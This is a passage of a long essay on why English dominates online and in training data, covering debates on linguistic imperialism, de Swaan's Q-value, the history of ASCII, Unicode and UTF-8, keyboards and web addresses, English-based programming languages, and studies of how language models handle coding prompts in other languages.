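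Much of the book covers the years after colonial rule, when British officials and experts promoted English teaching abroad. Phillipson found a 1956 cabinet report on the subject that the government had kept secret for thirty years, and concluded from it that political and economic interests had come first. He also attacks the doctrines that he believes a Commonwealth conference at Makerere in Uganda endorsed in 1961: that teachers should use only English in class, that the ideal teacher is a native speaker, that starting English earlier and teaching more of it is always better, and that using other languages lowers standards. Officials in a newly independent state who believed this would give English more school hours and money at the expense of local languages. The results from Cameroon are evidence against the advice to start early.

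In *World English* (2002), Janina Brutt-Griffler disputed the claim that Britain imposed English on its colonies, arguing that colonial governments mostly restricted it. They taught the majority in local languages, which was cheaper and less likely to leave educated people without suitable jobs, and reserved English for the clerks and officials they needed. Africans and Asians pressed for more English teaching because the language led to better work and helped them oppose colonial rule. Macaulay's Minute and Wood's despatch support her account of British policy, since both planned to teach English to a minority.

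Other critics emphasize speakers' choices. Bernard Spolsky argued that English spread mainly because people found it useful, and that governments' attempts to manage language had less effect than Phillipson supposes. Salikoko Mufwene argues that people adopt or abandon languages according to what they need in daily life, so the outcome depended on the kind of colony. In settler colonies such as Australia, indigenous people had to live in an economy that used English, and many of their languages died out. In colonies that Britain ran mainly for their raw materials, few people needed English, and local languages survived much better. Joseph Bisong wrote in 1995 that Nigerian parents send their children to English-language schools so that the children will grow up multilingual, and he objected to treating these parents as victims.

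Alan Davies's *Ironising the Myth of Linguicism* is the most detailed attack on Phillipson's theory. Davies had taught in the Edinburgh applied linguistics department, which Phillipson's book criticises, and his review is openly hostile. He argues that the theory cannot be tested, because if a former colony wants English, Phillipson can always answer that its people "have been persuaded against their better interests". Davies also finds the Makerere report less dogmatic than Phillipson does. The report recommended an early start to English only where this was to the child's advantage, and many of its proposed research topics concerned the learner's own language. But Davies grants that little British aid went to local languages.

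Burma, Bangladesh, Pakistan, Nepal, Sri Lanka and Malaysia all cut back English and later restored it, which Davies takes as evidence of local decisions. Nepal is the strongest example because Britain never ruled it. In the early 1970s its government banned English-medium schools to build the nation around Nepali. Middle-class parents sent their children across the border to English-medium schools in Darjeeling, and the government lifted the ban in the 1980s. Davies and two colleagues then surveyed English teaching in Nepal and found no schoolteacher in their sample who could read ordinary English. They advised starting English late in secondary school. Officials rejected this advice because most children left school long before then, so only the rich would have learned any English.

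Phillipson had anticipated part of this criticism. He denied that there was a conspiracy. When a former head of English teaching at the British Council, Britain's cultural agency, told him that Britain had no master plan, he replied that the demand for English was "largely created and orchestrated" from the rich English-speaking countries. In *Myths and realities of global English*, he later objected to British marketing of English as a universal "basic skill", which he thinks widens the gap between rich and poor.

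Phillipson's idea of structural inequality gives a better reply to Brutt-Griffler than the claim that Britain orchestrated the spread of English. The same colonial policy required English for the best jobs and taught it to few people, which created that inequality and made parents want English all the more.

Davies is right that a theory which counts both refusal and demand as signs of domination explains nothing. The narrower claim that people wanted English because governments rewarded it can be tested. If it is true, demand should weaken when a government withdraws the reward. Demand did not weaken in Nepal, although parents may well have been thinking of jobs in India, where English was still rewarded. By then the demand no longer depended on any one government's policy.

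### How a language gains from the people who already know it

The Dutch sociologist Abram de Swaan proposed a measure that helps to explain this. The Q-value of a language is the share of all people who speak it, multiplied by the share of multilingual people who speak it:

Q = (speakers ÷ population) × (multilingual speakers ÷ all multilinguals)

The first factor is how many people a learner could talk to directly. The second is how well the language connects its speakers to speakers of other languages, since multilingual people can pass messages between them.

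Suppose a country has 100 people. Of these, 30 speak only language A, 25 only B and 15 only C. Another 12 speak A and English, 10 speak B and English, and 8 speak C and English. English is nobody's first language.

| Language | Speakers | Share of population | Share of the 30 multilinguals | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.300 |
| A | 42 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.168 |
| B | 35 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.117 |
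| C | 23 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.061 |

A has more speakers than English, but English scores nearly twice as high because every multilingual person speaks it.

The same calculation works for a set of languages by counting everyone who speaks at least one of them. A person who knows only A and learns English can then talk to 60 people, including all 30 multilinguals, which gives 0.60. Learning B instead would let them talk to 77 people, but only 22 of the multilinguals, which gives 0.77 × 0.73, or about 0.56. English is the better choice by this measure. For a person who knows only B, A is still slightly better than English, at 0.56 to 0.55. But if five more speakers of A learn English, the figures become 0.59 for A and 0.60 for English, so English becomes the better choice for speakers of B too. Their best option changed because other people had learned English, without anyone forcing them.

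But if nobody in this country knew English, its Q-value would be zero, and communication within the country would give nobody a reason to learn it. The first 30 people must have learned it for some other reason, and in a colony the reason was usually a school, a court or a job that required it. If the 18 bilingual speakers of B and C had learned A instead, and the 12 bilingual speakers of A had learned B, A would have 60 speakers, including every multilingual person, and a Q-value of 0.60, twice that of English in the example. The same number of people would have learned a second language, with a better result for communication.

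The critics are therefore right that later learners choose English for good reasons, but colonial power shaped their options, as Phillipson argues. A government can impose a language on a small class and leave everyone else free to choose, but with more reason to choose that language. The Q-value counts a judge and a farmhand equally, and leaves out wages, the effort of learning a language and the amount there is to read in it. Most of these factors favour English further.

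It also measures how useful a language is to learn, which can differ from how useful it is to write in. In the example, if everyone is literate, an author who wants the most readers should write in A, which 42 people can read, rather than English, which only 30 can. But if only the 30 multilinguals have been to school and own a computer, all of them can read English and only 12 can read A. The first people online in a former colony were probably much like those 30, with an English education and a good income. As people who speak only A, B or C come online, writing in those languages should become more worthwhile, unless people have got used to reading and writing in English or find their own script hard to type.

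### Britain's part and America's

British settlers took English to North America, and British rule left it in the courts, ministries and universities of countries from Ghana to Malaysia. After 1945 Britain lost most of its empire, and the United States, which already had the largest economy, became the leading funder of science. Colonial rule alone cannot explain why English kept spreading after the empire ended. France and Portugal also left their languages in African schools and ministries, but neither became the usual second language of scientists and businesspeople elsewhere, and Indonesia, a former Dutch colony, gave up Dutch altogether.

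The clearest sign of American influence is the demand for English in countries that Britain never ruled. Dutch and Swedish schools teach it intensively, and Brazilian and Japanese scientists publish in it. British trade and diplomacy had some influence there too, but most of this growth came after 1945, when American universities, companies and films offered greater rewards. British and American roles overlapped, since the United States taught English in its own colony, the Philippines, and Britain continued to promote the language, as the cabinet report of 1956 shows. In *English*, an article about the shift from the British Empire to a "corporate empire", Phillipson argues that the World Bank, which is based in Washington, took over the role of colonial regimes in education.

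Rwanda, a former Belgian territory, shows how the influences combine. Laitin and Ramachandran give two kinds of reason for its change to English. First, the government hoped for foreign investment and technology, and for closer ties with the East African Community and the Commonwealth. Rwanda had joined the Community, whose founding members were once under British rule, in 2007, and the Commonwealth admitted it in 2009. Second, the country's new leaders had grown up in English-speaking exile and distrusted France, whose army they accused of helping those who carried out the 1994 genocide. British rule explains why Rwanda's neighbours and returning exiles used English. The hope of investment and technology would have been much weaker if the world's largest economy had worked in another language.

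## Character codes, keyboards and web addresses built for English

To write online in Hindi or Amharic, a person needs a computer that can store the letters, a way to type them and a font that displays them. English speakers had all three by the end of the 1960s. Speakers of many other languages waited decades longer, and some still don't have all three.

### Seven bits

Computers store text as numbers, and a character encoding is the rule that assigns a number to each character. By 1960 American manufacturers used so many encodings that their machines could not easily exchange text, so the American Standards Association set up a committee to agree on one. The committee published the American Standard Code for Information Interchange, or ASCII, in 1963. It gives each character seven binary digits, or bits, which allows 2⁷ = 128 codes. In the 1967 version, 33 of these are control codes, such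 as the one that starts a new line. The other 95 are the space, the digits, punctuation and the letters A to Z in upper and lower case.

In *Some Evolving Conventions and Standards for Character Information* (1969), John Little of the US National Bureau of Standards explained why ASCII uses seven bits. The committee first tried six bits, but 64 codes were too few. Eight bits would have allowed 256 codes, but the committee thought it wasteful to transmit an extra bit with every character. The 1963 version had no lowercase letters, even for English.

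The committee did consider other languages. ANSI's *American National Standard X3.4-1986* (1986), a later edition of ASCII, reprints the original criteria, which required the Latin letters A to Z and "consideration" of alphabets with more than 26 letters. The committee therefore put little-used symbols such as brackets straight after Z, where other countries could replace them with their own letters. Germany used seven of these positions for ä, ö, ü, their capitals and ß. Typists could also print a letter, go back one space and print an accent over it. Even Britain had to replace a symbol, because ASCII had no pound sign.

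Ten replaceable codes were enough for German or Swedish but not for Greek, Arabic or Hindi. The Soviet standard of 1967 solved the problem with two control codes, one to switch the machine to Russian and one to switch it back. Soviet engineers gave most Cyrillic letters the codes of the Latin letters that sound like them. If a machine missed the switch, МОСКВА (Moscow) came out as "moskwa", which a Russian could still read. But this arrangement made Russian words harder to sort alphabetically, and only 31 of the 33 letters fitted. The American committee had moved the underline sign at a Russian delegate's request, to keep the Cyrillic letters together.

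President Johnson made ASCII a federal standard in 1968. A year later Vint Cerf, then at the University of California in Los Angeles, proposed using it for connections between computers on the network that grew into the internet. In *ASCII format for Network Interchange* (1969), Cerf suggested placing each seven-bit code in an eight-bit byte whose first bit would always be 0. The memo is still in force, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical rules for the internet, made it a formal standard in 2015 (IETF, *STD 80, RFC 20 on ASCII format for network interchange*, 2015).

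### Incompatible codes and romanised typing

A byte has room for 256 codes, and ASCII used only half of them. Little predicted that communities such as libraries, chemists and users of non-Latin alphabets would fill the other half in different ways, and he saw no particular interest in codes longer than eight bits. Over the next twenty years, this largely happened with alphabets, as governments and companies designed their own codes, often several for the same language. Russian had at least four in common use. Chinese and Japanese, which needed two bytes for most characters, also had competing codes.

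Files often lacked a reliable label for the code they used. If someone typed Привет ("hi") in Microsoft's Cyrillic code and the recipient's computer decoded it with the Western European one, the screen showed Ïðèâåò. English text usually arrived intact, because nearly all of these codes kept ASCII in their first half. In the 1990s many Indian newspapers published online in their own fonts, which displayed pieces of Devanagari or Tamil letters in place of Latin ones. Readers had to install a different font for each paper, and search engines could index only meaningless strings.

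Held, Harris and colleagues (2023), in *A Material Lens on Coloniality in NLP*, argue that poor early support for other scripts forced speakers of many languages to give up their own script and type in Latin letters. Arabic speakers used digits for sounds that Latin letters lack, so *marhaba* ("hello") became "mar7aba". Nearly every phone can now display Devanagari, but many Hindi speakers still type Hindi in Latin letters. They have no fixed spelling, so the word for "no" may be "nahi", "nahin" or "nhi". Software that expects Devanagari may fail to recognise such text as Hindi. Bad encoding could therefore reduce the amount of usable Hindi text even if people keep writing in Hindi.

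Other people switched to English, though nobody seems to know how many. Much depended on how well they could already write it. Few Russians in 1990 could have written a long letter in English, but a graduate of Calcutta University had been writing in it since secondary school. Encoding problems therefore probably pushed more people into English in the former British colonies than elsewhere.

Text messages cost more to write in some scripts than in others. European telephone engineers designed them in the 1980s with a limit of 140 bytes, or 1,120 bits. The default alphabet uses seven bits per character, which allows 160 characters. It includes é, ñ, ø and the Greek capitals but no Cyrillic, Arabic or Indian letters. A single letter outside this alphabet, even the Polish ł, normally switches the whole message to 16 bits per character, which allows only 70. A longer message is sent in parts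 of 67 characters, because each part must also carry instructions for joining them. Someone who wrote 160 characters in Hindi script therefore paid for three messages, while an English speaker paid for one. Writing the same number of characters in Roman letters saved the Hindi speaker two thirds of the cost. Later standards added seven-bit alphabets for Turkish and the main Indian languages, but they helped only where phones and networks supported them.

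### Unicode and UTF-8

Engineers at Xerox and Apple started Unicode in the late 1980s to give every character in every script its own number. Unicode's first 128 numbers are the same as ASCII's. The Hindi letter क is number 2,325 on any device, so no Russian or French letter can appear in its place. Version 18, released in September 2026, has 172,808 characters, according to the Unicode Consortium's *ICU 79 Released* (2026).

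Computers still need a way to turn these numbers into bytes. The first methods spent at least two bytes on every character, and Yergeau (2003), in *UTF-8, a transformation format of ISO 10646*, notes that they did not work with much of the existing software. In September 1992 Ken Thompson devised a method that did, UTF-8, following criteria set by Rob Pike. They wanted to use Unicode in their operating system, Plan 9, without disrupting it. UTF-8 gives a character between one and four bytes, depending on its number:

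| Character number | Pattern of bits | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 127 | 0xxxxxxx | English letters, digits |
| 128 to 2,047 | 110xxxxx 10xxxxxx | Most Cyrillic and Arabic letters, é, ñ |
| 2,048 to 65,535 | 1110xxxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx | Devanagari, Thai, Ethiopic, Korean, most Chinese |
| 65,536 to 1,114,111 | 11110xxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx | Most emoji, rare Chinese characters |

To encode क, a program looks up the row for 2,325, which is the third. It writes the number in binary, 100100010101, and adds four zeros at the front to fill the sixteen places marked x. It then splits the digits into 0000, 100100 and 010101 and puts them into the pattern, giving 11100000 10100100 10010101.

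In UTF-8, the first bit of every ASCII character is 0, and the first bit of every byte in a longer character is 1, so a program can't confuse the two. A plain ASCII file is therefore also a valid UTF-8 file. People switching to UTF-8 had to convert all their Russian, Hindi or Japanese archives but could leave their English ones unchanged.

The number of bytes per character exaggerates the disadvantage of some scripts, because their characters hold more. Here are the names of five languages, each in its own script and in Latin letters:

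| Language | Name | Characters | Bytes in UTF-8 | Bytes in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Russian | русский | 7 | 14 | 7 (russkiy) |
| Hindi | हिन्दी | 6 | 18 | 5 (hindi) |
| Amharic | አማርኛ | 4 | 12 | 8 (amarinya) |
| Korean | 한국어 | 3 | 9 | 8 (hangugeo) |

A Korean character is a whole syllable, so Korean text needs almost no extra bytes. Hindi needs the most, because its vowel signs count as separate characters of three bytes each. The extra bytes hardly matter for most websites, since one photograph takes up more space than a long article. They matter more for language models whose tokenizers start from bytes, and a later section covers how this affects users.

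Unicode also added some scripts much later than others. The Unicode Consortium's *Supported Scripts* lists 23 in the 1993 version, including Arabic, Thai and nine scripts of India. India and Thailand already had national codes that Unicode could adapt. Unicode added Ethiopic, Khmer, Sinhala and the Myanmar script in 1999, in the same version as Viking runes. It added N'Ko, an alphabet used across West Africa, in 2006, and Adlam, which two brothers in Guinea invented for Fula, only in 2016.

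### Fonts, keyboards and spell-checkers

Unicode encodes scripts, and a single script can serve many languages, as the Latin script does for thousands. Some writers confuse scripts with languages. Kupfer's *A more inclusive Internet for who?* contrasts the world's more than 7,000 languages with the roughly 150 that Unicode supports, but 150 was about the number of scripts. The Unicode Consortium says in its *FAQ* that it has encoded scripts for all the world's languages, but that many hundreds of languages still lack keyboards, fonts or basic language data.

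Every major operating system and browser takes its language data, such as the names of the months, the order for sorting words and the rules for forming plurals, from a database that the Unicode Consortium maintains. In October 2026 the database covered 185 languages, 100 of them well enough for a full set of menus, 12 only well enough for documents such as spreadsheets, and 73 only well enough for a phone to offer the language as a choice. Much of the work depends on contributors from each language's community. The requirements rise with every release, so a language can drop to a lower level when its contributors stop. Faroese and Sardinian dropped to the lowest level in the September 2026 test version.

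Keyboards can be a problem even for languages written in the Latin script. Written Yoruba has tone accents, and dots under some vowels. Both take extra effort to type on an ordinary keyboard, so many people leave them out. *Oko* ("farm"), *ọkọ* ("husband"), *ọkọ́* ("hoe") and *ọkọ̀* ("vehicle") then look the same to readers and in training data. A phone without a Yoruba spell-checker may underline every word as a mistake or replace some with English words.

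In Myanmar, a local solution caused new problems. The country's script was in Unicode from 1999, but for years most devices could not display it properly because this requires software that stacks some letters and reorders others. In the mid-2000s, developers in Myanmar released Zawgyi, a font that worked without such software. It used Unicode's numbers for shapes printed from left to right. In the word နေ ("stay"), for example, the vowel sign stands to the left of its consonant, although speakers pronounce it second. Unicode stores the consonant first and Zawgyi stores the vowel first, so a search typed in one system does not find the word in the other. Zawgyi also had several numbers for the same sign in different widths, so people could store one word in several ways that looked the same. This made text hard to search, sort or translate by machine. The font also used numbers that Unicode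 had assigned to minority languages such as Shan and Mon.

Most phones in Myanmar used the Zawgyi encoding by the time cheap smartphones arrived in the 2010s. Anyone who switched to Unicode while their friends still used Zawgyi sent and received garbled messages. The country switched in 2019, twenty years after Unicode encoded the Burmese script, when the government set a date and Facebook converted text between the two systems. For much of that time, the main obstacle was the habit of using Zawgyi within Myanmar rather than American practices.

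### Web addresses

The early rules for internet names allowed only the Latin letters A to Z, digits and hyphens, so even a site entirely in Arabic needed a Latin address. In 2003 engineers agreed on a way around this, internationalised domain names, which browsers convert into ASCII before looking them up. For example, भारत, the Hindi word for India, becomes "xn--h2brj9c". The ending of an address, such as .com or .eg, had to stay in Latin letters until 2010, when Egypt and Russia were among the first countries to get endings in their own scripts.

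Few sites use these names. In June 2026, OBDILCI found them on 0.16 percent of the most visited sites, although 12 percent of sites in the sample had a Russian version and 6 percent an Arabic one. The share may be higher on the whole web, because the sample favours Western sites. Use is low partly because many websites and email services reject such names or addresses, and partly because most organisations already had a Latin address by 2003 and gained little from a second one. *AI Is Rewriting the Internet. But in Whose Language?* (CircleID, 2026) describes the rejections as still affecting millions of people.

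Web addresses in Latin letters make the web harder to use for people who cannot read those letters, but they probably explain little of the shortage of online text in languages other than English. Japanese companies have always been able to publish in Japanese under a Latin address, and have done so.

### Intention and path dependence

ASCII's designers saved bits because transmission was expensive. They met the needs of English in full, made room for other alphabets where they could do so without taking anything away from English, and left users of other languages to make substitutions. The standards documents contain no sign that they wanted to hold those languages back.

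The historian Thomas Mullaney, who studies Chinese computing at Stanford, criticises such systems for "false universalism". In the passage quoted in China Books Review's *chinese type* (2025), he includes ASCII in a list of technologies from Morse code to digital typography. He also said, according to the Computer History Museum's *Creating the Chinese Computer* (2024), that Chinese became "a problem" only when inventors came up with the telegraph and the typewriter. The phrase "false universalism" describes ASCII's later history well, but it fits the original design less well. The code was an American standard by name, and Little expected other alphabets to have their own codes. It became universal because American computers and networks spread, and because later engineers did not want to break existing files and programs.

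Economists call this path dependence, which means that an early choice lasts because abandoning it keeps getting harder. Thompson had a good reason to build UTF-8 around ASCII, since few people would have adopted a system that made every existing file unreadable. Compatibility with ASCII also helped every other script, because it made Unicode easier for software companies to adopt. But it made the advantage of English permanent, although that advantage is small in UTF-8.

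Chinese was much harder to adapt to computers than any alphabet because it has tens of thousands of characters and a keyboard has only a few dozen keys. In 1959, an engineer at MIT built a prototype Chinese computer, the Sinotype. According to Stanford Global Studies, engineers in China, Taiwan, Japan and the United States then spent three decades looking for ways to fit the script to a keyboard. Afra Wang, who interviewed Mullaney, says IBM and the CIA were among the organisations that worked on the problem. People in China also adapted imported machines by rewriting printer software and adding memory cards that stored the shapes of characters.

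Most people now type Chinese in pinyin, the official system for writing Mandarin in Latin letters. They type "beijing", the software lists the characters that match, and they choose 北京. Pinyin worked badly at first, partly because the Cultural Revolution made it difficult to teach the Latin alphabet. The Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *80,000-plus characters, one keyboard* attributes its revival in the 1980s and 1990s to political stability, rising incomes, larger computer memories and a market that companies could not ignore. One drawback, Wang notes, is that rare characters fade from use when input software does not support them.

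Few languages besides Chinese have had thirty years of technical work supported by a state, a market and foreign laboratories. Smaller languages no longer need all of that, because Unicode and UTF-8 work for everyone and a few volunteers can write the software for a phone keyboard. But someone has to do this work for each language and maintain it, and companies have little reason to pay for it when a language's speakers have little money to spend or can already use English. People can overcome almost any technical handicap of a script if enough of them find the work worth paying for, as they did with Chinese, but Shan is less likely to attract that money.

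Character codes do not seem to be the main reason other languages are short of digital text. Somali, Swahili and Zulu need only the letters A to Z, but all three are short of it. Swahili fits ASCII partly because missionaries and colonial governments replaced the Arabic letters in which it had mainly been written. Japanese and Russian have far larger shares of the pages in Common Crawl than of the world's speakers, despite decades of garbled text.

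Hindi and Thai make a closer comparison, because both scripts entered Unicode in 1993 and take three bytes per character. Britain ruled India and taught its graduates in English, but no European power colonised Thailand, whose schools and universities teach mainly in Thai. Thai has far fewer speakers than Hindi, yet OBDILCI found a Thai version on 3.8 percent of popular sites and a Hindi version on 3.0 percent. The number of bytes per character cannot explain this difference. Schooling may not be the only reason for it, because Thailand is also richer than India and its script is easier for software to display.

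## Programming languages based on English

Thai and Hindi speakers still need some English to program a computer, even one that handles their script perfectly. Nicholas and Bhatia claim that programming languages appeared in English first, which is easy to confirm because nearly every widely used one takes its words from English. The effect on training data depends on how much English text programmers write as a result.

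### Where the English is in a program

Here is a short Python program that reads a list of prices from a file, next to the same program in an invented Spanish version of Python:

```
Python                            With Spanish keywords and names

import json                       importar json

def read_prices(path):            definir leer_precios(ruta):
    # Load the list of prices         # Carga la lista de precios
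    with open(path) as file:          con open(ruta) como archivo:
        return json.load(file)            devolver json.load(archivo)
```

Python has 35 keywords, the fixed words that give a program its structure, and five of them appear here: import, def, with, as and return. Translating them is easy, because a small program can change *importar* back to *import* before Python runs the code. A Chinese version of Python already exists, according to *The Teacher's Dilemma* (2025). Ordinary Python already allows the programmer to write the function name, the variable names and the comment (the note after the # sign, which Python ignores) in Spanish.

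But json, open and load are names from Python's standard library. Programmers have also published hundreds of thousands of packages, nearly all with English names, and somebody would have to translate every one and keep the translations up to date. If the price file is empty, both versions stop with the message "Expecting value: line 1 column 1". Most explanations of that message are in English too. Stack Overflow, the best-known question-and-answer service for programmers, requires English on its main site.

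Even keywords do not always translate word for word. Swidan and Hermans (2023) point out in *A Framework for the Localization of Programming Languages* that code also follows English word order. A natural Turkish version would put *iken*, the word for "while", after the condition instead of before it. The designer of a French version has to decide whether to accept *repete* for *répète*. Chinese text uses brackets that look almost the same as Python's, and typing the wrong kind causes confusing errors.

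Many programming languages use English keywords because American and British research dominated early computing and designers elsewhere followed its example. British colonial rule explains little of this. Python's designer is Dutch, Ruby's is Japanese, and a team in Rio de Janeiro made Lua, which has a Portuguese name ("moon") and English keywords. These designers wanted programmers in other countries to use their languages, and those programmers already knew words like "if" and "while" from older languages.

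### What English costs learners

Guo (2018), in *Non-Native English Speakers Learning Computer Programming*, analysed 840 responses to a survey on a programming education website. The respondents lived in 86 countries and had 74 native languages. They had trouble reading teaching materials, discussing technical matters, reading and writing code, and learning English and programming at the same time. According to *Multi-sourced AI Tutor for Non-Native English Speaker Students* (2026), they were also reluctant to ask questions because they feared making mistakes.

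The respondents wanted simpler English without slang, more pictures, and built-in dictionaries, and some said that programming had motivated them to improve their English. They seem to have expected to keep working in English. But the survey could not reach people who had given up, or who had never found the website because they knew no English, so it probably understates how much of a barrier English is.

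Swidan and Hermans cite a comparison in which 71 percent of Libyan students, but only 2 percent of Australian students, called error messages a major difficulty in learning to program. The two groups probably differed in more than language, but language seems the most likely cause of so large a gap.

The best-known test of translated keywords uses Scratch, in which children build programs by snapping together blocks labeled in any of many languages. In *Learning to Code in Localized Programming Languages*, Dasgupta and Hill (2017) studied more than 15,000 users in Brazil, Germany, Italy, Norway and Portugal. The number of different kinds of block a child had used grew faster among children who used Scratch in their country's main language than among children in the same countries who used it in English, even after allowing for time spent on projects, productivity and social activity on the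 site.

However, the children chose their own settings, so those who used English may have differed in other ways. They had also already used more kinds of block. The Community Data Science Collective's *Learning to code in one's own language*, a blog post about the study, notes that it compares only children who managed to use Scratch at all. All five languages use the Latin script, and many German and Norwegian children learn English early, so the benefit could well be larger for a child who reads only Arabic or Tamil.

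Swidan and Hermans describe an experiment in India with university programming videos that had English slides and a spoken explanation in either Hindi or English. Students from Hindi-medium schools did worse with the English explanation than with the Hindi one, and worse than students from English-medium schools who heard English. The English-medium schools that colonial policy favoured therefore still give some Indians an advantage when they learn to program. In another Indian experiment, however, students on a course in Tamil and English learned no more than those taught only in English, though they talked more in class.

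### Programming languages in other languages

The most successful alternatives are part of commercial products. The Russian company 1C sells accounting and business software that programmers adapt in 1C's own programming language. Every operator has a Russian and an English form, such as *Если … Тогда* and *If … Then*, and programmers can use both in one program, according to 1Ci's *Purpose and brief description of 1C:Enterprise language*. A department that HSE University runs jointly with 1C teaches the 2025/2026 course *Business Applications Development on the Platform 1C:Enterprise* in Russian. Companies buy the software to do their accounts, which gives programmers a reason to learn the language whatever they think of its keywords.

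Microsoft Excel spread in a similar way. Swidan and Hermans consider it probably the most widely used programming language with extensive translation. A German user types SUMME where an English user types SUM, and the file works in both versions.

Qalb (قلب, Arabic for "heart") is an Arabic version of Lisp, one of the oldest programming languages. The programmer and artist Ramsey Nasser made it as an art project to show the beauty of Arabic on a computer. It takes only Arabic numerals and accepts the tatweel, a character that stretches a word for visual effect without changing its meaning. Yet some code editors show Arabic backwards with the letters disconnected, and some of Qalb's error messages include English terms such as "null". Wenyan, a programming language in Classical Chinese, has error messages in English.

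Programmers who choose a language like Qalb find hardly any libraries, tutorials or colleagues who can read it, and employers ask for Python or Java. Every programmer who chooses Python makes it more useful to the next one, as each new speaker does for English in de Swaan's model. *EmbeddedKittens* (2026) notes that language models work best in common programming languages such as Python and Java, so Qalb programmers also give up much of the help that AI could provide.

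Hedy avoids some of these problems because it is only for beginners. Felienne Hermans, a Dutch computer scientist, began it in December 2019 after the 12-year-olds she taught struggled with Python. *The Story of Building Hedy* (Hermans, 2024) describes how the software converts each Hedy program into Python and runs the result. Children start with very simple rules and add more at each level until they are close to writing Python. They can use keywords in their own language and mix in English ones as they learn them. About 500,000 people a month used Hedy in 2024, according to the podcast 10 Minute Teacher (2024).

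Hedy also shows how much harder it is to translate the surrounding text than the keywords. Volunteers translate it through a website, Weblate, which in February 2026 listed 67 keywords and 71 languages. On average, 56 percent of the keywords had been translated into each language. The figure was 24 percent for the 641 menu texts and error messages (Weblate's *web texts*, 2026) and 7 percent for the 734 texts in the workbooks (Weblate, 2026). Where a translation is missing, Hedy shows English. Somali had a full set of keywords, while Swahili and Bengali, which have far more speakers, had none, so coverage depends heavily on who volunteers.

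### Code as a source of English text

Developers train language models on code as well as on ordinary text. For Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, about 17 percent of the training tokens were code, twice the share that came from text in languages other than English. A model probably learns little English from a keyword such as "while", because the keyword has the same function in every program. It probably learns more from comments, documentation and discussions between programmers, because these are mostly ordinary prose.

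Bhuiyan, Bala Kumar and Staicu (2026), in *Write in English, Nobody Understands Your Language Here*, measured the natural languages used on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They ran a language detector on 1.7 billion messages and examined samples of code and documentation. The table gives the percentage of each that contained a language other than English.

| | 2015 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
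| Messages about problems and proposed changes | 4.2 | 11.3 |
| Projects' introductory documentation | 3.7 | 13.0 |
| Code files, in comments | 3.6 | 11.9 |
| Code files, in text that the program displays or stores | 3.2 | 9.6 |
| Code files, in names chosen by the programmer | 0.14 | 0.28 |

The study focuses on non-Latin scripts and probably misses a lot of Spanish and Portuguese. English still clearly dominates, especially in the names of variables and functions. Python has accepted names in other scripts since 2008, so technical limits no longer explain this. Programmers may avoid such names because they would have to keep switching keyboard layouts, or because they expect foreigners to read the code.

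The share of messages in languages other than English had nearly doubled by 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released. AI assistants may since have encouraged people to write comments in their own languages, as Bhuiyan and colleagues suggest.

Korean rose from 0.3 percent of messages in 2015 to 5.2 percent in 2025. India is also among the countries where the number of contributors is growing fastest, but the study gives average shares for ten languages, including Greek at 0.01 percent, and Hindi is not one of them. Engineering colleges teach mostly in English in India and mostly in Korean in Korea, which probably explains much of the difference. Some Indians may also write Hindi in Latin letters, which language detectors can miss. The contrast between the two countries is some of the clearest evidence that colonial schooling still affects which language people write in online, at least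 among programmers.

Programmers also enforce the use of English. Bhuiyan and colleagues found the phrase "write in English" 3,801 times and "write in Chinese" 1,334 times. Some developers accommodate other languages. On one project, a maintainer welcomed a contribution in Russian and used translation software to answer it.

Models cannot learn from all the code that contains human languages other than English. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (Katzy, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found far more German in companies' private code than in open projects. It also says that some researchers treat code containing other languages as a "data smell", a sign of poor quality, and advise against training on it. Korean comments are becoming more common, but such filtering would remove them from the training data.

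### Asking for code in other languages

A programmer can now describe a task in Japanese and get working Python. Tokumasu, Kondo and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *A Study on the Impact of Natural Language Differences in Prompts*. They gave seven models problems in English, Japanese and Chinese and ran the resulting programs. They also tried five languages with less data. The table shows the percentage of problems from AtCoder, a Japanese programming contest site, that DeepSeek-V3.2, the strongest model tested, solved.

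| Difficulty | English | Japanese | Chinese | Bulgarian | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (easiest) | 94.7 | 95.2 | 94.2 | 93.1 | 81.5 |
| B | 92.6 | 93.1 | 91.5 | 86.8 | 76.2 |
| C | 79.9 | 78.8 | 80.4 | 79.9 | 74.6 |
| D | 52.9 | 55.0 | 58.2 | 60.8 | 45.5 |

English had no consistent advantage over Japanese or Chinese here. Results were worse in Thai at every level, but the researchers translated the Thai problems by machine and no Thai speaker checked the translations, so part of the gap may come from translation errors. Weaker models depended much more on English. The smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, for example, solved 76 percent of the level B problems in English but only 50 percent in Japanese.

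The results also depend on where the problems come from. AtCoder publishes its problems in Japanese and English, while LeetCode, another contest site, uses English and Chinese. On LeetCode's medium problems, DeepSeek solved 87 percent in Chinese, 83 percent in English and 69 percent in Japanese. Tokumasu and colleagues think the models may have seen published solutions to these problems during training. If so, some of a model's apparent skill in a language is familiarity with solutions posted in it.

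Tests on more realistic tasks had similar results. In *Large Language Models for Code Generation from Multilingual Prompts*, Afrin, Midolo and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 460 Python and Java tasks from real projects, using prompts in English and translations into Chinese, Hindi, Italian and Spanish that native speakers had corrected. English prompts did not always produce the most correct code. Chinese prompts did better for single Python functions with all three models, but no language was consistently best for Java. Hindi prompts tended to produce riskier code. Programmers who write prompts in Spanish still need some English vocabulary. The translators often had to restore English terms that GPT-4 had translated, such as "key", the label under which a program stores a value, which had become *clave* in Spanish.

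Katzy and colleagues labelled 12,500 code comments that five small models wrote in Chinese, Dutch, English, Greek and Polish, and found up to 15 times as many language errors in the other languages as in English. The best models now available are newer than any in these three studies and probably do better.

Speakers of languages with plenty of data can avoid much of the difficulty of getting a program written by asking an AI model in their own language. This helps less with reading and maintaining the program. Afrin and colleagues found that models usually chose English names and often mixed English into the comments, even when the prompt was in another language. Tokumasu and colleagues cite an estimate, based on more than 30 million GitHub contributions, that AI wrote about 29 percent of the Python functions. When programmers publish such code, a request in Hindi can add English text to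 the next model's training data.

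## Social platforms that launched in English

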